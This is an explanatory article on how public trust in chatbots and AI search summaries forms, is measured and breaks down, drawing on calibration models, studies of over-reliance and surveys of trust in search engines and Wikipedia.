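# Public trust in AI information sources: how it forms, goes wrong and breaks down

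## What trust in an information source means and how it is measured

Public trust in AI information sources is the extent to which people expect chatbots and AI-written search summaries to give them correct answers. Like search engines and encyclopedias, these systems are information intermediaries, which stand between readers and original sources and shape what readers see of them. An AI information intermediary uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to write answers that draw on sources the user does not read. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) describes AI interfaces as gatekeepers because they select, rank, summarise and rephrase information, often obscuring where it came from. Research on trust in machines began before chatbots, with studies of autopilots and factory controllers, and most of its terms are now used for AI systems too.

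### What the user can inspect

A search engine ranks its results but leaves much of the judging to the reader, who sees a title, an address and a few lines from each page, then decides which to open and whom to believe. An encyclopedia article gives the reader one text instead of several to choose from. Wikipedia articles come with references and a public history of every edit, and everyone sees the same page, so a reader who finds an error can correct it for everyone else.

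An AI search summary is a prose answer above the ordinary results, usually with a few links attached. The best-known example is Google's AI Overviews, which Google says reach more than 2 billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026. Google returned a summary for 13.7% of all the queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries were missing from the first page of results for the same query, so a user who scrolls down to compare will often not find a summary's sources there. About 11% of the summaries' claims lacked support in the pages they cited, and this had little to do with how credible those pages were, so recognising a reputable source among the links is also a weak check. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found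 that the most visible sources in AI summaries on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, were mostly Baidu's own subdomains.

A chatbot user may not even know whether an answer had sources. Chatbots can search the web, but they do not do so for every question, and the companies do not disclose what triggers a search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), written by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes an example from January 2026. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT flatly denied that it had happened. Two days after the raid, the centre asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. A search engine's failures are also often easier to see than a chatbot's. CJR noted in an earlier test that a search engine given an exact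 quotation either highlights the matching text or reports no results, whereas ChatGPT rarely declined to answer and produced false attributions when it could not find the source.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Surveys and experiments try to measure trust in the sense of a person's expectation that a source's answers are correct, and they do so by asking people. Many philosophers think trust involves more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can only end in disappointment. Someone whose alarm clock breaks, for example, may be disappointed but hasn't been betrayed. "Risk-assessment" theories require less, holding that to trust someone is to think that relying on them carries little risk. Critics object that this removes the distinction between trust and reliance. The survey definition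 is enough for studying whether people's expectations match a chatbot's accuracy, because it doesn't require a view on whether a chatbot can have goodwill. Baier's definition may still apply to the companies that make these systems, since they can break promises.

Reliance is behaviour. It means acting on an answer or adopting it as one's own. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that is still central to the field, places trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and factors such as lack of time or the effort of using the machine affect whether one leads to the other. People who get news from AI can rely on it without fully trusting it. They "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", the researcher Nick Hagar told a panel that CJR reported on in February 2026, but they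 find a quick condensed answer too convenient to give up.

The trust people report can also depend on the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about factual errors in chatbot answers. One respondent reported trusting the information completely when a mistake would not matter, and at 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. Since the chatbot is no more accurate when the stakes are low, the respondent seems to be describing a willingness to rely on it more than an estimate of its accuracy. A survey question that uses the word "trust" will measure some of both.

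Reliability is the share of a source's answers that are correct on a stated kind of question. A source's reliability varies with the kind of question. For example, ChatGPT wrongly denied Maduro's capture but could presumably have named the capital of Venezuela. Reliability is a property of the source, not its users, so opinion polls can't measure it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration of trust is the match between how accurate people think a source is and how accurate it actually is. If a source answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly but its user believes it gets 92 right, the user's trust is 12 percentage points too high.

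| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All answers | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Discrimination is the difference, 15 points: how much more often the user accepts a right answer than a wrong one. (A related quantity, the detection rate, is the share of a source's errors that its user notices.)

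A user can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, and knowing how often a source errs is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong. If this user learns that the true figure is 80, the 12-point error disappears. But if they respond by rejecting 20 answers at random instead of 8, they will on average reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. They now accept 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination has fallen to zero.

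*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties more finely. Participants read an LLM's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers measured calibration with expected calibration error. They sorted the estimates into bins by confidence and averaged the absolute gaps between mean confidence and actual accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight. Because this measure ignores the direction of the gaps, it does not show whether people trusted too much or too little. The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A user who put 92% on every one of the 100 answers above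 would have a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUC of 0.5.

Participants reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. If only acceptances are scored and ties count half, the user in the table has an AUC of 0.575, so a discrimination of 15 points is close to what participants achieved. The models were early ones, and most participants were lay readers judging hard material. People might do better on questions about their own field.

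The phrase "calibrated trust" comes from research on automation. Lee and See credit the idea of calibration to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994, and their own review gave it the form that later authors use. They call trust that exceeds a machine's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which leads to disuse. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally for recipes and for legal citations has low specificity. Discrimination,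 as the table uses the term, is roughly specificity at the level of a single answer.

### When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

Whether the 16 wrong answers the user accepted count as overreliance depends on what else the user could have done. Suppose the user replaces the eight rejected answers with answers from their own knowledge. If half of those are right, the user ends up with 76 plus 4, or 80 correct, the same as if they had accepted everything. If only two are right, the total is 78, and accepting everything would have been better. A person who knows little about a subject and has no time to look further can sensibly accept every answer from a source that is right 80% of the time. The same behaviour looks careless if one click on a dependable page would have settled each question.

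Overreliance is accepting wrong answers when the person could have done better by checking or using their own judgement. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct answers that would have helped. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sorts AI advice by whether it is better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone.

Many experiments have used the simpler standard that people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this standard leads to contradictions. When people assisted by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in the same data, most of the lost performance may come from accepting wrong advice, which means they followed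 it too much by the simple standard.

Their remedy starts from the cases where the AI and the person's own first answer differ. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases. Guo and colleagues compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the one with the better expected payoff. They then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

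- Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's payoff, and B is the person's actual payoff. Rm is the ideal decision-maker's payoff if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but could choose when. Δ is the most that combining the AI's and the person's answers could add over the better of two strategies, always following the AI or always following one's own answer. A person who follows the AI the right number of times but on the wrong questions has no reliance loss and a large discrimination loss.

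This split changes how some well-known results should be interpreted. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original team suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably makes this discrimination loss look large, because it assumes the ideal decision-maker fully knows the observed data, but the conclusions held up under a coarser version. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from consulting their opinions, and accepting every AI answer was close to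 the best anyone could do.

### The measures and what they miss

Researchers have no single measure of trust or reliance, and several common ones can point in different directions for the same person.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | How strongly people agree with a statement such as "I trust this chatbot" | Has no unit in common with accuracy; people may have different questions and stakes in mind |
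| Estimated accuracy | How many answers in 100, or how likely one answer, people think is right | People may rely on a source for reasons other than accuracy |
| Agreement with advice | How often the final answer matches the source's | Counts people who would have given that answer anyway |
| Switching | How often people drop their first answer for the source's | Needs a first answer; does not show whether the switch was wise |
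| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves towards the source's | Needs a first estimate that differs from the advice |
| Willingness to pay | The most people would give up for an answer | Mixes expected accuracy with stakes, income and the person's own ignorance |
| Click-through | How often people open a cited source | Does not reveal why they clicked or stayed |

Agreement scales have no unit, which seriously limits what they can measure. A rating of 5 out of 7 is not a claim about accuracy, so it cannot be compared with how accurate the source is. The scales can show that one group trusts a source more than another does, or that trust has fallen since last year. To judge whether trust is too high, a researcher needs to measure it in the same terms as the source's reliability.

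Behavioural measures have a different weakness, which is that agreement with an AI may be coincidental. Someone who was already wrong, and then sees the same wrong answer from an AI, counts as overreliant under the older definitions although the advice changed nothing. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had people answer first, see the advice and then revise. This design allows better measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong people who switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of initially right people who keep their answer despite wrong advice. For numerical answers, weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the advice and their first answer. Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight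 of 0.5.

Asking participants for their own answer first makes the experiments less like ordinary life, where people mostly look things up because they do not have an answer. Giving an answer first may make participants more attached to it, or more alert. Nearly all the experiments in the review also used lay participants, and about a third used a simulated AI.

These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects an answer, and that a long answer can be partly right. A user may accept the general direction of an answer but doubt one figure in it. The researchers propose tracking how much of the output people adopt over a whole session and whether they get the outcome they wanted, which for advice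 may take weeks to show.

Click-through data come from real use, but they are an ambiguous measure of trust. In browsing records from a panel of users, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found clicks on the sources cited in AI Overviews in only about 1% of visits. Some of the users who didn't click will have believed the summary, but others cared too little to check, already knew the answer and wanted a reminder, or scrolled past to the ordinary results. Those who did click may have wanted more detail or suspected an error.

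## How people could learn whether a source is reliable

People who never open the source pages for an AI answer still form a view of how much to trust it. They can consider how often the AI has been right in their experience, its reputation, its manner, and how well the answer fits what they already know. Philosophers studied this kind of evidence before chatbots existed, mostly by asking how a layperson can judge a doctor, a scientist or a witness. They disagree about how well a layperson can do this, if at all.

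### Whether a layperson can judge an expert

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that laypeople usually can't learn whether a source is reliable. Nobody has the time or training to gather evidence for more than a small part of what they believe. It can still be rational for them to believe an expert if they have good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. But a patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally need to know what doctors know to be sure, and if she asks other doctors, she is relying on them instead. Hardwig thinks laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks. Otherwise, he thinks they should defer to the expert and let the expert rule on their objections, even those that still seem good to them, unless they see signs of bias or bad faith.

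Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that this deference need not be blind. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think they are good. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person has real expertise, even without learning the subject.

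Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use these criteria but doubts that they can do what Goldman wants. If a mechanic's new brake pads work, that shows he can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In a serious dispute, such as the one over Covid lockdowns, the experts also disagree about what counts as success. Levy concludes that people use credentials and track records to extend trust from institutions they already trust to new people and claims. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the criteria conscientiously and still trust the wrong experts.

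How easily people can check an AI answer depends on the question. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet formula will find out within a minute whether the answer works, which is the kind of check Goldman has in mind, but someone who asks why an empire fell may never find out whether the answer was right. Levy mentions ChatGPT as a system whose success a novice can easily observe, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. Novices can notice those breakdowns, but a fluent answer with a wrong date looks the same as one with the right date. Hardwig's condition is also hard to meet, since users often can't tell whether a chatbot searched for anything before it answered.

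### Reputation and agreement between sources

A source's reputation lets people benefit from tests that others have done, if anyone has done them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, note that in a small group, where many members know a person directly, her behaviour can correct her reputation. Reputations that spread more widely often pass between people who cannot assess them. People then accept a reputation because it is widely accepted, and it can become inflated as it spreads.

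Agreement between sources has a similar weakness, which Goldman sets out with Bayes' rule. Suppose source X supports a claim, and then source Y does too. Y's support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y supports it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y supports it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y merely repeats X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so its agreement does not change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as it does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. If both answers to a yes-or-no question seem equally likely at first, and two sources are each right 80% of the time, one "yes" makes "yes" 80% likely. A second, independent "yes" raises that to about 94%, but a copied one leaves it at 80%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind this argument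 is not true in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic for pure copying is hard to fault, though, and an AI search summary that agrees with an encyclopedia may have copied from it.

People seem to treat agreement as evidence when they have nothing better. In an experiment in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning* (2024), participants came to trust a source more if, on questions where nobody told them the right answer, it often agreed with one they already trusted. This is sensible if the sources are independent. But Levy points out that it is hard for an outsider to establish independence even among scientists, who have good reasons to rely on each other's work.

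### Plausibility and manner

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. Some assess whether the source is competent and honest, while others assess the content. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, and if the sentence conflicts with one of them, the listener has a reason for doubt. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil is a doctor, because medical training takes many years. This check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs that come to mind anyway, but it also misses a lot for the same reason.

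Some psychologists have argued that people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In later experiments that used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. If Sperber and colleagues are right, we should expect people to scrutinise an AI answer more when it matters to them whether it is true.

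But people need some knowledge of a subject to scrutinise a claim about it, and they mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out. If they have never heard of a battle, a false claim about it will not contradict anything they know. Thomas Grundmann also makes a philosophical case against scrutinising authorities' claims, arguing that once laypeople learn what an authority believes, they should set aside their own reasoning on the matter. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), a philosopher's blog post, criticises this view. Grundmann's advice may be good for a source that has already earned its authority, but for a source of unknown quality it would remove one of the few ways of finding out whether the source is reliable.

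When people have their own opinion on a question, they can judge a source by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) gives a formula for questions with two possible answers. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser is independently right with probability *b*, they will agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% reliable adviser on 62% of questions and with a 95% reliable one on 68%. They will rank the two advisers correctly but underrate both if they treat agreement as accuracy. Someone who is only guessing will agree with every adviser half the time, so they can't tell which advisers are more reliable. People can do better by giving more weight to questions where they feel sure of their own answer.

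Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with you goes wrong when it shares your mistakes. In one of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. Advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time and, separately, agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. Among the other half, stated trust rose with how often an adviser agreed with them but not with how often it was right. More accurate advisers did influence their final answers more, but agreement had the larger effect. Counting dots is very different from answering factual questions, but a chatbot that repeats a common misconception would gain trust in the same way from users who hold it.

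Manner is the weakest of the cues. Goldman allows that a quick, smooth reply may show that an expert has thought about an objection before, but skilled debaters and coached witnesses can be just as smooth. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained people find it hard to detect lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds. People still form impressions quickly. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time (a correlation of 0.73). A chatbot can write just as fluently when its answer is wrong, so its fluency is poor evidence of accuracy.

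### What unnoticed errors do to a track record

A user's own experience of a source looks like better evidence than any of this, but it includes only the errors that the user notices. Let *r* be the source's reliability and *d* the user's detection rate. Suppose that the user counts every other answer as a success. The source then seems to be right whenever it is right, and also whenever it is wrong and the user misses the error:

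perceived reliability = *r* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *d*(1 − *r*)

| Detection rate | An 80% reliable source looks | A 95% reliable source looks | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% reliable | 95% reliable | 15 points |
| 50% | 90% reliable | 97.5% reliable | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 98% reliable | 99.5% reliable | 1.5 points |

If people noticed only 10% of errors, a hypothetical rate, both sources would look excellent, and the difference between them would appear to be a tenth of its real size. People would also take a long time to notice that difference. After 50 answers, about 36% of those using the 80% reliable source would not have noticed a single error, even though it had made about ten.

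The formula assumes that users never mistake a right answer for a wrong one. If they reject a share *f* of right answers, perceived reliability becomes *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*), and the apparent gap between two sources is the real gap multiplied by *d* − *f*, which is the users' discrimination. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones therefore have trouble telling which sources are more reliable. The user in the previous section's example noticed 20% of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the right answers, so a real gap of 15 points would look like a gap of 2.25 points.

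Users also notice errors more often in some sources than in others, which can make a less reliable source look more reliable. If they notice half the errors of the 95% reliable source but only a tenth of the errors of the 80% reliable one, the better source looks 97.5% reliable and the worse one 98%. Users who learn from experience could therefore prefer a chatbot to a search engine simply because the chatbot's errors are harder to see.

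A user who knew the detection rate, *d*, could estimate the source's error rate by dividing the share of answers in which they noticed errors by *d*. But users have no record of the errors they missed, so they can't work out *d* themselves. If a user notices errors in 2% of answers, the source could be 80% reliable (with a *d* of 10%) or 90% reliable (with a *d* of 20%). To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the answers properly.

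### How one error can make trust collapse

The same user who overlooks most errors may react strongly to one they do notice. Suppose someone thinks a source is either sound, meaning right 99% of the time, or unsound, meaning right 50% of the time, and is 95% sure that it is sound. The first answer turns out to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is sound is now

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.28

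After a single mistake, the user's estimate of the chance that the next answer will be right falls from about 97% to 63%. This is reasonable, because a sound source rarely makes errors and an unsound one makes them constantly. A user with a decent alternative might well stop using the source, and trust would then have collapsed, meaning that it had fallen far and would stay low.

A good record protects against this. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the source is sound by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98, and each error divides them by 50. After five right answers and then an error, the user is still 92% sure that the source is sound. But this protection depends on whether the user could have noticed errors in the record. The last column below is for a user who notices only one error in ten and knows that they miss the rest.

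| What the user has seen | Sure that it is sound, if they notice every error | Sure that it is sound, if they notice one in ten and allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 95% |
| One error | 28% | 28% |
| Five answers with no noticed error | 99.8% | 96% |
| The same five, then one error | 92% | 33% |
| The same five, then two errors | 19% | 1% |

For the user who misses most errors, an answer that seems fine is weak evidence that the source is reliable, because an unreliable source's answer would probably have seemed fine too. Each such answer raises the odds that the source is reliable by only about 5%, and it would take 78 of them to offset one noticed error, compared with six for the user who notices every error.

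Most users probably make no such allowance. If they notice only one in ten of a source's errors and count everything else as a success, even the unsound source will seem to be right 95% of the time. In a typical run of 20 answers, they will notice one error and count 19 successes, which is enough to make them almost certain that the source is right 99% of the time, when it is actually right half the time. Noticing one more error would do little to reduce their trust, but it could fall quickly if something revealed the errors they had missed, such as a news report or a question about their own job.

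In the model, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the user's final confidence. An error followed by five right answers also leaves them 92% sure. But a user who stops using the source after the error never sees those five answers, so an early error can do lasting damage that the same error would not do later. Errors scattered through a long, good record should do little harm, while several close together should do a lot.

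### Where the model falls short

Because the model includes only two types of source, its users form more extreme beliefs than they should. Suppose a user notices every error of a source that is right 90% of the time. In ten typical answers, nine successes outweigh one error, and the user drifts towards believing that the source is 99% reliable. If the source is right 80% of the time, two errors outweigh eight successes, and the user drifts towards 50%. The dividing line is at about 85%. A user who allowed for intermediate levels of reliability would avoid these extremes and react less sharply to a first error.

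Real users may also mix their judgement of the source with their judgement of the claim. In the example, the user knows that the answer was wrong, but in practice people often decide that an answer is wrong because it conflicts with what they believe, and then trust the source less. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) discusses simulated agents who learn in this way. The order of the evidence does matter for these agents, and in earlier simulations they did no better than agents whose trust never changed, and in some conditions did worse. People may also give some errors more weight than others, such as an error on an easy question when they expect an AI system to fail on the questions that people find hard.

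The largest simplification is to give a source one level of reliability. Reliability varies by topic, and a chatbot's maker may replace the underlying model from one month to the next. Sperber and colleagues observe that adjusting trust to each topic and situation takes mental effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Someone who does this can stop trusting a chatbot on grammar because it got a football score wrong, or trust its medical answers because its recipes work. The problem is worse because people catch more errors on some topics than on others. A lawyer will catch many of a chatbot's errors about law, where she needs its help least, but few of its errors about medicine. Her experience with legal questions is the best evidence she has, but she can use it to judge the medical answers only if the chatbot is about equally reliable on both subjects.

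## Surveys and studies of trust in search engines and Wikipedia

People have used search engines and Wikipedia for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to find out which cues users rely on to judge them. Search engines gained wide trust early, although few users knew how they worked. Wikipedia attracted a huge readership but also a lot of distrust, even though an early test found its science articles nearly as accurate as those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

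### How much people trust search engines

In Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012), a survey of 2,253 American adults, 73% of search engine users said most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy, and 91% said they found what they were looking for always or most of the time. The 73% figure can't show whether trust was too high, because "most" could mean 55% or 95% of the information. The question about accuracy also covered only the information people found, so those who avoided dubious websites may have been rating their own choices as much as the search engine.

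Much of this trust may have come from easy questions. Pew had run a similar survey in 2004, and its author, Deborah Fallows, explained in Search Engine Watch's *Survey* that most people were doing simple searches. "It's pretty hard to fail" at many of them, she said, and quick answers made people confident. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Search Engine Users Happy, But Unaware* (2005) described the same users as strikingly unaware of how search engines operate and present results. If Fallows is right, people formed their general impression from searches that almost any engine could handle, which were a poor guide to how well an engine would handle a hard medical or political question.

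Pew repeated several of its 2004 questions in 2012:

| | 2004 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Online adults who use search engines | 84% | 91% |
| Internet users who search on a typical day | 30% | 59% |
| Searchers who are very confident in their search abilities | 48% | 56% |
| Searchers who always find what they are looking for | 17% | 29% |
| Searchers who call search engines fair and unbiased | 68% | 66% |

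Daily use almost doubled and people became more confident in their own searching, but the share who thought search engines were fair hardly changed. In 2012, 55% of searchers also thought the quality of results was improving, against 4% who thought it was getting worse. If habit or better results raised this kind of trust, the share should have grown. One possible explanation is that the people who took up searching later were more sceptical. Only 54% of searchers aged 65 and over called search engines fair, compared with 72% of those under 30, so an influx of older users could have hidden a rise among people who had been searching all along.

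Some people also trusted search results despite bad experiences. In 2012, Pew Research Center found that 41% of searchers had got conflicting results and been unable to work out which were correct. Since 73% thought most or all of what they found was accurate, at least 14% must have been in both groups. They may have blamed the websites rather than the search engine, which had shown them the disagreement.

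People are warier of news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, an international survey, found that 32% trust the news they find through search engines, while 37% trust most news most of the time. The five-point gap suggests that people trust news in search results only a little less than news in general. Pew's 2012 survey asked Americans about information of every kind, so the two surveys do not show that trust in search has halved since then.

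### Whether people trust the ranking

Besides surveying people about search engines, researchers can test their behaviour by changing the order of the results. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eyes of American college students during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant to the task. Those given worse rankings looked more carefully but still did less well.

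Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement. However, five other people rated the links for relevance, so a student who clicked on a poorly rated link may have thought it was relevant.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany, who rated the results themselves after each task (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when the researchers moved it to second place and about 50% when they moved it to the bottom. Nobody who saw the normal order chose any of the last five results, but when those results appeared in the top half of the page, some got up to 10% of first clicks. Position had more effect than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had by far the larger effect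 on what they clicked.

There is little evidence for the decline in trust in Google that the title suggests. Most of the participants were studying library science or related subjects, and may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the results after using them, and people who have just found an answer on a page will probably rate it as relevant, so the ratings could overstate how much relevance influenced their clicks. The two experiments used different students, tasks and judges, and any of these differences could explain the different result.

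Following the ranking is also often sensible. If the best result is usually at the top, a person who takes the first plausible link saves time and loses little. The German students spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a results page in its normal order and 37.6 seconds on a reversed one. But in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the page, especially when they were looking for information rather than a particular website.

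None of these experiments tested whether people believed what they read. A student who clicks the first link trusts Google to find a relevant page, but may still doubt what the page says.

### Searching to check whether something is true

Media literacy guides often advise people to search online when they doubt a news story. In five experiments with American participants, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They collected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants judged whether the articles were true, with or without a prompt to search first.

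In the first experiment, the prompt raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true from roughly 30% to 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. The other four experiments also found a rise. One took place three to six months after the articles came out, which left time for fact-checks to appear, and another used only stories about Covid-19.

Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles. The last column below shows the change in discrimination, which is the change in belief for true articles minus the change for false ones.

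| Experiment | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | Same people, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4 | Same people, Covid-19 stories | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

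When the researchers compared separate groups, searching made people more inclined to believe both true and false articles, and perhaps slightly better at telling them apart. When they asked the same people twice, searching seems to have made them worse at telling true from false. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". But the experiments that asked people twice had no group that did so without searching, so judging an article again may explain part of the change. The differences in the last column are also small, and the increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that searching raised belief in general and did not reliably help people tell true from false.

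In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Of those searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose only among people who got lower-quality results. Those whose results were in the better half for quality were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. Since the researchers did not assign the results at random, the people who got lower-quality results may have differed in other ways.

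Some people got bad results because of what they typed. About 9% of the queries repeated a false article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false story claimed that Covid lockdowns were causing an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the full phrase, so people who searched for it mostly found other sites repeating the story. Aslett and colleagues call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. This is an example of the copying problem in Goldman's argument, since low-quality sites often reuse each other's stories.

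The same process helps when an obscure site is right. In experiment 1, searching raised belief in true articles by 10.5 points for those from low-quality outlets and 4.5 points for those from mainstream ones. People seem to use search results as corroboration mainly when they have no strong opinion of the original source.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility, already fairly low, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. This shows that searching can reduce belief in false claims, but a general increase in scepticism would have produced the same fall.

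### Wikipedia's accuracy and its reputation

From the start, critics objected that an encyclopedia anyone can edit might contain anything. The science journal *Nature* tested Wikipedia's accuracy in 2005, soon after one of its articles was found to have falsely linked a former aide of Robert Kennedy to Kennedy's assassination. As Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, the journal sent experts 50 pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and *Britannica*, without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, an average of about four per Wikipedia entry and three per *Britannica* entry. *Britannica* disputed the results, and *Nature* published a response.

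The comparison counted errors but did not measure the share of statements that were correct. An entry with four errors is 92% accurate if it makes 50 statements and 99% accurate if it makes 400. The count also included omissions, which depend on what a reviewer thinks an entry should cover. The sample contained only science entries, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of Wikipedia's biographies or political articles, where people have stronger motives to insert false claims.

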